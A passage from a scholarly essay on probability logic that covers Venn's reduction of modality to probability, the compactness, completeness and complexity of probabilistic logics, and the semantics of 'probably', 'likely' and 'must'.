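In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn proposed reducing modality to probability instead. He thought logicians had failed to make sense of "possible" and "necessary" and should leave these words to the theory of probability. "Possible" would then mean "has a probability above 0", "impossible" would mean "has probability 0", and "necessary" would mean "has probability 1". This reduction would appeal to philosophers who distrust modality but need probability for science.

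Shaffer argues that the reduction fails on every interpretation of probability, because each allows something possible to have probability 0. But his examples compare probability with logical possibility, and Venn's defenders can reply that each interpretation should be compared with a kind of possibility that matches it more closely.

| Meaning of probability | Shaffer's example of a logical possibility with probability 0 | A sense in which it is impossible |
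|---|---|---|
| A person's degree of belief | something that her evidence leads her to rule out | impossible given what she believes |
| Long-run frequency | the decay of an electron | impossible under the laws of physics |
| Support from the evidence | a steady-state universe, which under certain conditions would have a bright night sky | impossible given that the night sky is dark |

Shaffer takes Venn to be concerned with logical possibility, and on that reading the examples count against Venn. They do not refute the view that each kind of possibility reduces to the matching kind of probability. Shaffer again requires a one-to-one match between possibilities and probabilities, which is more than a definition needs. For example, we can define "heavier than a kilo" in terms of weight, even though we cannot work out an object's exact weight from the fact that it is heavier than a kilo.

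Null possibilities are a better objection, because they remain after the matching. The device that picks a random number can produce 0.3, but the chance that it does is 0. Venn's own interpretation, which takes probabilities to be long-run frequencies, has a similar problem even without a continuous range of outcomes. Suppose that in an endless series of tosses a coin lands heads only on tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers. The share of heads is 1/10 after 100 tosses, 1/100 after 10,000, and 0 in the long run. Venn would have to call heads impossible on this coin, although it happens infinitely often.

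Regularity, the requirement that everything possible have a positive probability, would remove the mismatch. But Venn could not use it to eliminate modality, because we must know what is possible before we can choose the probabilities. Merging events in Cosyns's way would make Venn's equations true, but only by counting 0.3 as impossible before the draw that produces it.

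## What these logics can express and what can be proved in them

Frisch and Haddawy did not give PD4 a complete set of inference rules, and later results show that part of that task was impossible. The more a language can express about probability, the harder it usually is to prove what follows from premises. The numbers and quantifiers that accompany the modal operator cause more of this difficulty than the operator itself.

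### Languages of increasing strength

The table gives one sample sentence for each kind of language. A logician can add nesting or quantifiers to any of the first three.

| Language | Sample sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | There is at least an 80% chance of rain. | P(Rain) ≥ 0.8 |
| Sums | Rain is at least twice as likely as snow. | P(Rain) − 2P(Snow) ≥ 0 |
| Products | Rain and a train strike are independent. | P(Rain ∧ Strike) = P(Rain) × P(Strike) |
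| Nesting | It is 90% likely that the chance of rain is at least one half. | P(P(Rain) ≥ 0.5) = 0.9 |
| Quantifiers | Some town has at least an 80% chance of rain. | ∃x(Town(x) ∧ P(Rain(x)) ≥ 0.8) |

PD4 has bounds, in the form of intervals, together with nesting and quantifiers. It has neither sums nor products.

A language with "at least" and "not" can already express "at most", "less than" and "exactly". For example, rain has probability at most 0.8 when "no rain" has probability at least 0.2. But no single sentence in such a language can express that rain is at least as likely as snow without fixing a number for either. We would need a separate sentence for every number *r*, of the form "if snow has probability at least *r*, so does rain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof of this limit by Lorenz Demey and Joshua Sack.

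The reason is that a sentence mentions only finitely many numbers. Take a model where rain and snow are equally likely, and where no combination of them, apart from tautologies and contradictions, has a probability equal to any of those numbers. We can then make snow very slightly more likely without moving any probability past one of the numbers. The sentence keeps its truth value, although rain is now less likely than snow.

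Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1990), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, removed this limit by allowing sums of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The addition rule then becomes a single formula, P(A ∧ B) + P(A ∧ ¬B) = P(A). A logic that can only state bounds on individual probabilities needs a separate formula for each pair of values that P(A ∧ B) and P(A ∧ ¬B) might take.

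Stating that two events are independent requires multiplying probabilities, and sentences with products can be true only if some probabilities are irrational. If a sentence about sums with rational coefficients has a model, it has one in which every probability is rational. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, show that this fails for products. Suppose that "A and B" has probability 1/2, and that A is as likely given B as B is by itself. Then P(A ∧ B) = P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B)², so B must have probability 1/√2, which is irrational.

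### Most birds fly, and Tweety probably flies

Quantifiers raise a question about what the probabilities measure. Compare "more than 75% of birds fly", an example from Fahiem Bacchus, with "the probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9", an example from Halpern. Both date from 1990. In symbols they are:

- Px(Flies(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.75
- P(Flies(Tweety)) > 0.9

In the sentence about birds in general, the measure is on individuals. Px governs the variable x, much as "every x" does. If all birds have the same weight, the formula is true when more than three-quarters of them fly. In the sentence about Tweety, the measure is on possible worlds, and the formula is true if the worlds where Tweety flies have a total weight above 0.9.

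A vase of marbles can involve both measures. Suppose someone puts in four black and four white marbles, then adds a ninth that is as likely to be black as white. In one possible world 5/9 of the marbles are black, and in the other 4/9 are. The probability that the ninth marble is black is 1/2. Each of the other eight has the same colour in both worlds, so its probability of being black is 1 or 0.

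"Every bird has a probability above 0.75 of flying" doesn't mean the same as "more than 75% of birds fly". If we know exactly which birds fly, each bird's probability of flying is 1 or 0, whatever proportion of birds fly. Conversely, each of four birds may have a 0.9 chance of flying even if, by bad luck, none of them does.

The modal reading fits the sentence about Tweety directly, but not the one about birds in general. The truth of a modal statement depends on what holds in other worlds, whereas the proportion of birds that fly depends only on the birds in one world.

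A defender could reply that proportions are not probabilities, but this excludes much ordinary usage. An insurer who mentions the probability that a young driver has an accident often means the proportion of young drivers who have one.

A better reply turns the proportion into the probability of a random draw. If c is "the marble that someone draws", each world determines both the contents of the vase and the marble drawn, which gives 2 × 9 = 18 worlds. "There is an even chance that 5/9 of the marbles are black" becomes P(P(Black(c)) = 5/9) = 1/2, where the inner operator concerns the draw and the outer one concerns the contents of the vase. PD4 can express this, and its group condition holds if the nine worlds with the same vase contents form a group.

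The translation relies on a draw that need never happen, and we have to stipulate that each marble has the same chance of being drawn. The proportion therefore explains the probability, rather than the other way round. Translating a sentence about two individuals also requires two independent draws. For the vase with five black and four white marbles, the probability of drawing a black marble, putting it back and then drawing a white one is 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81. PD4 has models in which the draws are independent, but no sentence of PD4 expresses their independence.

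The defender can add that "necessarily" is a kind of "every", because it means "in every accessible world". Px then relates to "every" as P relates to "necessarily". This preserves the analogy with modality, but it also helps Kolmogorov's side, because his mathematics is the same whether a set contains birds or worlds.

### An inference that no finite proof can make

D4 and S5 have strongly complete proof systems, which means that any sentence that follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, can be proved from it. Each proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many premises. These logics are therefore compact, meaning that a set of sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets does.

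Probability logics with real-valued probabilities are not compact, even if they have only bounds and one measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample consists of the sentence P(p) > 0 together with P(p) ≤ a for every positive number a. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose any finite number of these sentences. One of the upper bounds among them is the smallest, say 1/1000.
2. Give p the probability 1/2000. All the chosen sentences are then true, so every finite subset has a model.
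3. Suppose that the whole set had a model. P(p) would then be some positive real number, and there would be a smaller positive number a. But P(p) ≤ a is in the set, and it would be false. So the whole set has no model.

No finitary proof system, in which every proof is finite, can be strongly complete for a logic that can express P(p) ≤ a for every positive a, as PD4 can. Together, these bounds imply that P(p) = 0, but a finite proof of this would use only finitely many of them. If the smallest bound it used were 1/1000, the proof would also show that a sentence with probability at most 1/1000 has probability 0. This is false, since p could have probability 1/2000.

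The argument assumes that probabilities are real numbers. If p could have an infinitesimal probability, the set with fractional bounds would have a model.

In practice the loss is small, because one can still prove that P(p) is at most a for any positive a. The procedure in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* would bring the upper bound on P(p) as close to 0 as desired without reaching it. The same holds for other unnested premises of the forms "at least" and "at most". If a lower bound on some probability follows from infinitely many such premises, every weaker lower bound follows from finitely many of them.

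### Completeness for single sentences

Logicians can still aim for weak completeness, which requires only that every sentence true in all models has a proof. Fagin and colleagues proved weak completeness for the language with sums. Heifetz and Mongin proved it in 2001 for a language with bounds and nesting, and observed that strong completeness was unattainable. *Coalgebraic Modal Logic for Dynamic Systems with Uncertainty* (Gallardo and Viglizzo, 2024) gives completeness proofs for operators with other meanings, including upper and lower probabilities and degrees of possibility.

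Ibeling and colleagues give a short list of axioms for sums and prove that the list is complete, using a method for solving inequalities that goes back to Joseph Fourier. To prove a sentence, we assume it is false, turn the assumption into inequalities and eliminate the unknowns one at a time. If the sentence is true in all models, the process ends in a contradiction.

For example, suppose that A and B each have probability at least 0.6. We want to prove that "A and B" has positive probability, so we assume that it has probability 0. Let y be the probability of "A and not B", and z the probability of "B and not A". Then:

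- y ≥ 0.6 and z ≥ 0.6, because A and B never happen together.
- y + z ≤ 1, because the two cases exclude each other.
- y ≤ 0.4, from the upper limit on y + z and the lower limit on z.
- 0.6 ≤ 0.4, from the two limits on y.

The last line is absurd, so "A and B" has positive probability. Each elimination corresponds to a step the axioms allow, so the method also yields a formal proof.

### Infinite rules and finite sets of values

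Allowing a rule with infinitely many premises can also restore strong completeness. A typical rule lets one conclude that A has probability at least r after proving, for every s below r, that A has probability at least s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zoran Ognjanović and Miodrag Rašković obtained a strongly complete system with infinitary rules in 1999, for a language without nesting or sums.

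Nobody can write out a proof with infinitely many premises. To know that all of them are available, we need a general argument about every s, which we would give in the metalanguage. The rule therefore relies on the ordinary mathematical reasoning that a formal proof system was supposed to replace.

Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, uses a rule of this kind for nested bounds, but only to derive theorems. He then shows that a finitary rule can replace it. If a sentence γ implies that A has probability at least r − ε, and ε is small enough, then γ also implies that A has probability at least r. How small ε must be depends only on the form of the sentences. In the simplest cases, the lowest probability that γ allows for A is a fraction whose denominator cannot exceed a certain size, so it cannot be arbitrarily close to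 r without being equal to r.

Nesting causes a further problem when there are infinitely many premises. Zhou proves that a set of nested sentences can have no model even if it already contains every bound that the limit rule would add and each of its finite subsets has a model. In a parallel result, the economists Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet had shown that a coherent series of a player's beliefs, beliefs about beliefs and so on does not always correspond to a probability distribution in one of Harsanyi's models.

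Another solution is to restrict probabilities to a finite set of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Then "p has probability at most 0.05" implies that p has probability 0, so the inference doesn't need infinitely many premises. Ognjanović, Aleksandar Perović and Rašković discuss such a system. But these values rule out a fair die, since each face would need probability 1/6. They also rule out two independent events with probability 0.1 each, which would happen together with probability 0.01. Using hundredths would allow these two events but not the die.

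### Whether the numbers are to blame

Restricting the numbers that occur in sentences, while letting the probabilities themselves be any real numbers from 0 to 1, does not restore strong completeness. Zhou proves this with systems of linear inequalities about probabilities on trees, but a lottery shows more simply how it can happen. Suppose that:

- Anna has a probability below 1/2 of winning.
- For each other player, the probability that Anna or that player wins is at least 1/2.
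- For any two players, the probability that both win is 0.

With ten other players, Anna can have a 0.45 probability of winning and each of the others 0.05. A similar assignment works for any finite number of players, but none works for infinitely many. Anna's probability falls short of 1/2 by some positive amount, and each other player's probability must be at least that amount. A large enough finite group of them would then have a total probability above 1.

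Zhou concludes that strong completeness fails because the syntax contains explicit probabilities. This conclusion has some support, because the problem disappears if a language has countably many unnested sentences and can only distinguish probability 0 from positive probability. For each sentence that must have positive probability, we choose a world where it is true and where every sentence that must have probability 0 is false. By the compactness of ordinary logic, such a world exists if every finite set of these requirements is met in some world. We then give the chosen worlds the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

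A language can lack compactness without containing any numbers, so the diagnosis is too narrow. With only "at least as likely as", one can state that no two of infinitely many lottery tickets can both win, that all are equally likely to win, and that each is more likely to win than a contradiction is to be true. These statements can all be true together for any finite number of tickets, but not for infinitely many. The problem therefore comes from comparing the sizes of positive probabilities, with or without numbers, and "possibly" and "necessarily" do not express such comparisons.

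### How hard it is to find a model

Weak completeness guarantees that every sentence true in all models has a proof, but not that anyone can find the proof quickly. A sentence is true in all models exactly when its negation has no model, so computer scientists study the equivalent problem of deciding whether a sentence has a model.

For sums without nesting or quantifiers, Fagin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sentence has a model is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution can be checked efficiently, and the problem is as hard as any other with this property. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) calls it surprising that the problem is no harder than the corresponding one for ordinary propositional logic. With 30 simple sentences there are more than a billion combinations of truth values, and a model might have to give a probability to each. But any sentence that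 has a model has one that gives positive probability to no more combinations than the sentence has symbols. The probabilities in that model are fractions of manageable length, so one can write it down and check it.

Allowing products of probabilities makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems that reduce to this one form the class ∃ℝ, which includes NP. Researchers suspect but have not proved that ∃ℝ is larger. Ibeling and colleagues show that the problem is already this hard for a language that can express only that two events are equally likely or that they are independent. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) finds the same difficulty when the sentences allow polynomials but each variable has only two values and no two variables occur in the same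 probability term, so multiplication makes the problem hard even without explicit connections between events.

The problem can be decidable even with nesting, as Zhou proves for his system of nested bounds. For modal probability logics with degrees of truth, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár showed in 2025 that the problem is PSPACE-complete if each world has access to only finitely many others. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In 2026, they identified fragments with probabilities, actions and knowledge that a computer can decide in polynomial time. The sentences in these fragments have a restricted form similar to "if all of these hold, then so does that".

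Combining nesting with time can make a logic undecidable. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes systems that change state at random, using sentences such as "with probability at least 0.9, the system will reach a state from which it is certain to shut down". *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that no procedure can decide whether a PCTL sentence has a model, even for a simple fragment of the language. But earlier work had shown that the problem is decidable if sentences can compare probabilities only with 0 and 1.

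### What quantifiers cost

In ordinary first-order logic, no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is valid, meaning true in all models. But if a sentence is valid, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. Martín Abadi and Halpern proved in 1994 that first-order probability logics generally have no such search procedure, so they have no complete finitary proof system, even for single sentences.

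Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026), in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, show that this happens even in very limited languages. They study Halpern's two logics, one with a measure on individuals and the other with a measure on worlds. Earlier proofs used polynomials, but theirs need neither addition nor multiplication. For the measure on individuals they use a predicate for a relation between two things, while for the measure on worlds a single one-place predicate such as "is red" is enough. Ordinary first-order logic with only one-place predicates is decidable, so adding a measure on worlds, which suits the modal reading better, makes a decidable language undecidable.

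A one-place predicate is enough because "is red" can hold of an individual at some worlds and not at others. Each individual corresponds to the event that it is red, so quantifying over individuals can serve as quantifying over events. The whole numbers can then label the rows and columns of an infinite grid whose squares are mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability. Any relation between whole numbers, such as "less than", corresponds to a set of squares, and the union of those squares is a single event. The relation holds between 3 and 5 if this event has a positive probability of occurring together with row 3 and column 5.

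Speranski and Grefenshtein express this idea in the restricted language using sequences of events, each half or a third as probable as the one before. Sentences about probabilities can then encode arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of axioms yields exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Not all of these results carry over to PD4. No procedure can decide whether its sentences are valid, because it contains ordinary first-order logic. But the proofs for Halpern's logics do not apply to PD4, because they rely on sentences stating that two probabilities are equal, and PD4 can compare a probability only with fixed numbers.

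A mathematician who keeps probability in the metalanguage does not escape incompleteness, because Gödel's theorem also applies to the set theory in which she reasons about measures. But she can easily conclude that P(p) = 0 if P(p) ≤ a for every positive a, because she can quantify over numbers. Halpern's logics also allow this, and they express the inference in one valid sentence:

∀a(a > 0 → P(p) ≤ a) → P(p) = 0.

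Greater expressive power makes proof harder here too. Speranski and Grefenshtein find that deciding validity without quantifiers over real numbers is as hard as deciding which arithmetical statements of the form "for every set of whole numbers, ..." are true, and that adding such quantifiers makes it harder still. They note that reasonable proof systems with infinitary rules can reach the first level of difficulty but not the second.

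## How "probably" and "at least as likely as" behave in inference

In the example of the stolen cash box, "probably" stood for "with probability above 1/2". Hamblin (1959), in *The modal "probably"*, doubted that the English word has anything to do with numbers. When we say that we shall probably be in the library this afternoon, he asked, "are we, even vaguely, using the metrical probability concept?" Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, report that his answer was no. If he was right, "probably" may be an ordinary modal word, similar to "necessarily" but weaker. In 1969 the logician John Burgess treated both words in a system called S5U, which adds an operator U for "probably" to S5. How similar the two words are depends on which inferences each supports.

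### A lottery with three tickets

*Logical (Conditional) Probability* lists three reasonable axioms for "probably":

1. "A or not-A" is probable.
2. A and not-A are never both probable.
3. If A implies B, and A is probable, then B is probable.

Necessity in serial models and "has probability above 1/2" both obey all three principles. A fourth candidate principle, that for any A, either A or not-A is probable, fails for a fair coin because heads and tails each have probability exactly 1/2.

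None of the axioms concerns conjunction, where "probably" stops behaving like "necessarily". Suppose one of three lottery tickets is chosen at random to win. Ticket 1 will probably lose, since its chance of losing is 2/3, and the same is true of ticket 2. But both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has probability 1/3, so it is not probable that both will lose. "Probably" is therefore not a normal operator. It doesn't behave like "possibly" either. If "A or B" is possible, then at least one of A and B is possible. But "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" is probable even though neither ticket will probably win.

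A higher threshold does not help. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is 0. *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* (2026) states the general fact that operators of the form "has probability at least x" are normal only when x is 1, where the operator is a kind of necessity, or 0, where it is true of everything.

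A weaker principle about conjunction does hold. If A and B are each probable, it is possible that both are true, as with the two events that each had a probability of at least 0.6. The principle does not extend to three statements, since each of the three tickets will probably lose but they cannot all lose.

Hamblin's semantics preserves the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" because it uses possibility measures, on which "A or B" is exactly as possible as the more possible of the two. Let "probably A" mean that A is more possible than not-A. If A and B are both probable, then not-A and not-B are each less than fully possible. "Not-A or not-B" is therefore also less than fully possible, which makes "A and B" probable. But if each of the three tickets is an equally possible winner, "ticket 1 will win" is just as possible as "ticket 1 will lose". On this account,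 "ticket 1 will probably lose" is then false, and it would be false even with a million tickets.

"Probably" also differs from necessity when we apply it twice. In D4, whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, but *Logical (Conditional) Probability* concludes that "probably A" and "probably, probably A" do not imply each other. Suppose that 40% of the coins in a box are double-headed and the rest have a 0.4 chance of heads. A coin drawn at random will probably land heads, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, yet we will probably not draw a coin that makes heads probable. If instead 60% of the coins have a 0.6 chance of heads and the rest are double-tailed, we will probably draw a coin that makes heads probable, but the probability of heads is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

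### Neighbourhoods in place of accessible worlds

In a Kripke model, if A and B are each true at every accessible world, then "A and B" is too, so it is also necessary. But A and B can each be probable when "A and B" is not, so no choice of accessible worlds can make □ behave like "probably".

Neighbourhood semantics gives each world a list of sets of worlds, its neighbourhoods, and counts □A as true at a world when the truth set of A is on that world's list. For the lottery, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the worlds where tickets 1, 2 and 3 win. The list for "probably" then has four entries:

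{w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₃}, {w₂, w₃}, {w₁, w₂, w₃}.

"Ticket 1 will lose" is true at w₂ and w₃, and "ticket 2 will lose" is true at w₁ and w₃. Both sets of worlds are on the list, but their overlap, {w₃}, is not.

Kripke's semantics is the special case where the list consists of every set that contains all the accessible worlds. The set of accessible worlds is then the smallest set on the list, and its members are the only worlds that all the listed sets share. The four sets in the lottery have no world in common, so no set of accessible worlds could produce them.

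Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, credits Arló-Costa with a model of this kind for high probability and extends it to nested lists, one for each threshold. Every set on the list for 0.9 is also on the list for 0.5. The lists can also express lower limits instead of exact probabilities. If we know only that the die lands odd half the time, the lower limit is 0 for "six" and 1/2 for "not six". In a Kripke model with a probability distribution at each world, the two values would have to add up to 1.

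Neighbourhoods make "probably" a modal operator in the broad sense logicians use, but they explain little. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds matter, and □A is true exactly when A is true in all of them. A list of neighbourhoods only records which propositions are probable, and in the lottery example we needed the probabilities to write that list.

### Kratzer's ranking of worlds

The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed a semantics that explains why something is probable without using numbers. It starts from the worlds that fit the known facts and ranks them by how normal they are. Suppose letters normally arrive the next day and normally reach the right house. A world where a letter does both ranks above a world where it does only one. A world where it arrives late at the right house and a world where it arrives on time at the wrong house are not ranked against each other.

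In her 1991 version, Kratzer uses David Lewis's rule for comparative possibility to derive comparisons of likelihood from this ranking. A is at least as likely as B when, for every world where B is true, some world where A is true ranks at least as high. "Probably A" means that A is more likely than not-A. The letter will probably arrive the next day, because it does so in the best world, and no world where it is late ranks as high.

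The rule goes wrong when several worlds rank equally, as the six results of a fair die do. It correctly makes "one or two" at least as likely as "three or four", and at least as likely as "five or six". But it also makes "one or two" (probability 1/3) at least as likely as "three, four, five or six" (probability 2/3), since the world where the die lands one ranks as high as each world where it lands three, four, five or six.

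Marushak reports in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* that Seth Yalcin raised this objection with a coin. Heads is at least as likely as heads and at least as likely as tails, so by Kratzer's rule it is at least as likely as "heads or tails". Kratzer's rule allows this faulty step in general, from "A is at least as likely as B" and "A is at least as likely as C" to "A is at least as likely as B or C". Halpern's *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* (1997) studies the same way of deriving a ranking of sets from a ranking of worlds, and the step is the central axiom of the resulting logic. The step also holds for Hamblin's possibility measures.

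Kratzer's rule also blocks some good inferences, such as the one from "A is probable" and "B is at least as likely as A" to "B is probable". This inference fails if we add a seventh world, where the die comes to rest on its edge, and rank it below the others. "The die lands on a number" is then probable, and the rule makes "it lands one" at least as likely. But "it lands one" is not probable, because "it does not land one" is just as likely.

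In 2012 Kratzer suggested a different rule, which ignores the worlds that A and B share. A is at least as likely as B unless some world where only B is true ranks above every world where only A is true. This rule gives the right result for the coin. There is no world where "heads" is true and "heads or tails" is not, so the tails world trivially ranks above all such worlds, and "heads" is not as likely as "heads or tails". The rule still gives the wrong result for the die. "One or two" and "three to six" share no worlds, and none of the four worlds in the second set ranks above the two in the first, so "one or two" counts as at least as likely as "three to six". The linguist Daniel Lassiter pointed out that the rule still allows the faulty step in all such cases.

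### Measures, and a way to do without them

Yalcin and Lassiter concluded that the semantics should contain a probability measure. At each world, the measure is defined over the worlds that fit the evidence, and A is at least as likely as B when A's measure is at least as great as B's. Holliday and Icard compiled sixteen inference patterns, mostly from Yalcin, of which thirteen seem valid and three seem invalid. The measure semantics classifies all sixteen correctly.

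Lassiter also argued for using numbers because people say that rain is twice as likely as snow, or that they are 95% certain of snow, and a ranking alone gives these phrases no meaning. Chung and Mascarenhas, in *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, report this argument but note that some theories add arithmetic to a ranking. The argument also leaves open whether comparisons without numbers need a measure. Kratzer thought that knowing what the words mean does not by itself give people the precise notions that scientists use.

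Holliday and Icard showed that a small change to the original ranking rule is enough. Under their rule, A is at least as likely as B when we can match each world where B is true with its own world where A is true, ranked at least as high, without reusing any A world. "One or two" is therefore at least as likely as "three or four", but not as likely as "three to six", because it has only two worlds to match with four. For finite sets of worlds, this rule also sorts all sixteen patterns correctly.

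| Comparison for a fair die | Kratzer 1991 | Kratzer 2012 | One-to-one matching | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One or two" is at least as likely as "three or four" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "One or two" is at least as likely as "three to six" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "One" is at least as likely as "one to six" | yes | no | no | no |
| "One or two" is more likely than "one" | no | yes | yes | yes |

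The new rule never contradicts a probability measure that ranks the single worlds in the same order. If each world where B is true has its own partner with at least as much weight, the partners together weigh at least as much as B. But the rule often leaves two propositions unranked. Suppose we know only that horses a, b, c and d are in order from most to least likely to win. Then "a or b wins" is more likely than "b or c wins". The rule doesn't rank "a wins" against "b or c wins", and it shouldn't, because a's chance might be 0.6 or only 0.4. Kratzer's 1991 rule would rank "a wins" as more likely.

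In *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021) proved that in finite models the matching rule yields exactly the logic of sets of probability measures. In that logic, A is at least as likely as B if every measure in the set makes A at least as probable as B. The logic of a single measure differs in requiring that any two propositions be comparable in likelihood, and Keynes denied that they always are.

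Their proof also shows how a ranking can take the place of numbers. To turn a measure into a ranking, they replace each world with a number of copies proportional to its weight. A coin with a 2/3 chance of heads becomes two worlds with heads and one with tails, all equally ranked, so matching worlds amounts to counting them. The copies are needed because, if a three-horse race has only one world for each winner, it is never true that the favourite will "probably" win, however far it outranks its rivals. Its one world cannot be matched with their two. We would have to split its victory into several worlds, say by the winning distance. Leibniz had the same difficulty with equally possible cases, because the answer depended on how he divided them.

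### Five teams in the World Cup

Speakers' judgements can rule out Kratzer's two rules and Hamblin's possibility measures, but they provide much less evidence about whether "likely" involves additive probabilities.

Krister Segerberg (1971) and Peter Gärdenfors (1975) found the complete laws of "at least as likely as" for a single measure. Some are easy to accept, such as the law that we can drop whatever two alternatives share. For example, "Brazil or Qatar is at least as likely to win the World Cup as the United States or Qatar" is equivalent to "Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States". Participants in a preliminary online study by Holliday and Icard unanimously accepted equivalences like this one.

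De Finetti conjectured that this law and a few equally simple ones would guarantee a measure that agrees with the comparisons. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong with an example that has five outcomes. Holliday and Icard restate it for the World Cup:

- Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
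- Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

No probability measure fits all four sentences. If one did, the probabilities on the "more likely" sides of the sentences would add up to more than those on the other sides. But the two totals are equal, because both count Argentina, China and Denmark twice, and Brazil and England once. Yet the four sentences do not violate any of the simple laws, and no example with fewer than five outcomes has this property.

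Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers have clear intuitions about such a list, and the further laws of the complete logic require even longer lists. Anyone who asserts all four sentences may be reasoning badly, whether she notices or not, but that is a claim about good reasoning, and some experts on probability reject it. Holliday and Icard cite Gaifman, who counts the law about shared alternatives, but not the stronger laws, among the core principles of uncertain reasoning.

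Judgements can also mislead when the relevant law of probability is simple. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Chung and Mascarenhas report that around 85% of participants chose the second option, although it implies the first. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", but when the experimenters excluded this reading, about 65% still chose the second option. No semanticist concludes that a conjunction can be more likely than one of its parts. Everyone in this debate therefore discards some judgements as mistakes, and uses the laws of probability to help decide which.

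### An unknown number of stars

Marushak argues that inferences do favour measures once there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose you know that the number of stars is finite but can set no upper limit, and you rank every number equally. You can then match the even numbers one to one with all the numbers, 2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3, and so on. By the matching rule, "the number is even" is at least as likely as "the number is even or odd", which is certain. It should follow that the number is probably even. But the odd numbers also match the even ones, so "even" is no more likely than "odd", and the inference fails as it did under Kratzer's 1991 rule.

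Holliday and Icard exclude such cases by banning infinite sequences of different worlds in which each ranks at least as high as the one before. They justify this by comparison with measures, which cannot give infinitely many worlds equal *positive* weights. Marushak replies that a measure can still give infinitely many worlds equal weight by assigning each probability 0. He adds that the ban fits badly with Kratzer's own theory, on which all worlds rank equally if nothing in the context makes one more normal than another. It is hard to see why this should be impossible just because there are infinitely many worlds.

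A measure can give probability 0 to each possible number of stars and probability 1/2 to the number being even, as Marushak wants, but it breaks Kolmogorov's sixth axiom, under which the probabilities of all the numbers would have to add up to 1. It obeys the addition rule only for finite sums, and no constructive proof shows that a uniform measure of this kind exists. Kolmogorov's measures work for an uncountable range, such as the possible values of a physical constant, but one-to-one matching fails there as well.

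If "there are exactly a googol stars" has probability 0, then comparing probabilities alone makes it no more likely than "0 = 1". Marushak therefore adds that A is at least as likely as B only if A is possible when B is and necessary when B is. This makes a googol stars more likely than a contradiction. But "there are 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ stars" is still no more likely than "there are 10¹¹ stars", since both are possible, neither is necessary, and both have probability 0. This violates one of Holliday and Icard's thirteen patterns, on which adding a genuine further possibility to a proposition makes it more likely.

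Marushak accepts the result. He argues that the two statements are false in equally many worlds, so they are equally likely to be false, and hence equally likely to be true. This is in tension with his argument against matching. There are also as many even numbers as numbers altogether, but he refuses to infer from this that "even" is as likely as "even or odd".

His argument shows that nobody has yet derived likelihood from a ranking of worlds in a way that works for infinite domains, not that orderings fail in general. Suzuki, in *Epistemic Modals, Qualitative Probability, and Nonstandard Probability*, ranks propositions directly, with no limit on the number of worlds, and obtains the inferences on Yalcin's list. Each of his rankings agrees with some probability function that may take infinitesimal values. However, Suzuki assumes what Kratzer hoped to explain. He does not derive his ranking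 of propositions from anything simpler, and one of his axioms is the general law that rules out the four World Cup sentences.

### Whether "must" means certainty

"Must" is the English word closest to □, and its strength is disputed. In the three accounts below, all probabilities are relative to the evidence.

| Account | "It must be raining" | "It might be raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal (von Fintel and Gillies) | Rain has probability 1. | Rain has probability above 0. |
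| Threshold (Swanson, Lassiter) | Rain has a probability above a high threshold, such as 0.95. | Rain has a probability above 0.05. |
| Conditional (Del Pinal) | Rain has probability 1, given that things are normal. | Rain has a probability above 0, given that things are normal. |

Someone looking at heavy rain would not normally say "it must be raining", and many linguists have inferred from this that "must" is weaker than a plain assertion. Von Fintel and Gillies, in *Must … stay … strong!* (2010), argue instead that the sentence sounds odd because "must" signals that the speaker has worked something out rather than observed it, however sure she is.

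In *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals*, Del Pinal compares the accounts using short scenes. Elli is certain that her watch is in box A or box B, finds that it is not in A, and concludes that it must be in B. Saying "It is almost certain to be in B" would be too weak, which is hard to explain if "must" only means "very probably". In another scene, Jasmine has read on two websites that it is raining and says that it must be. When it turns out not to be raining, she cannot defend herself by saying that she only said it *must* be raining.

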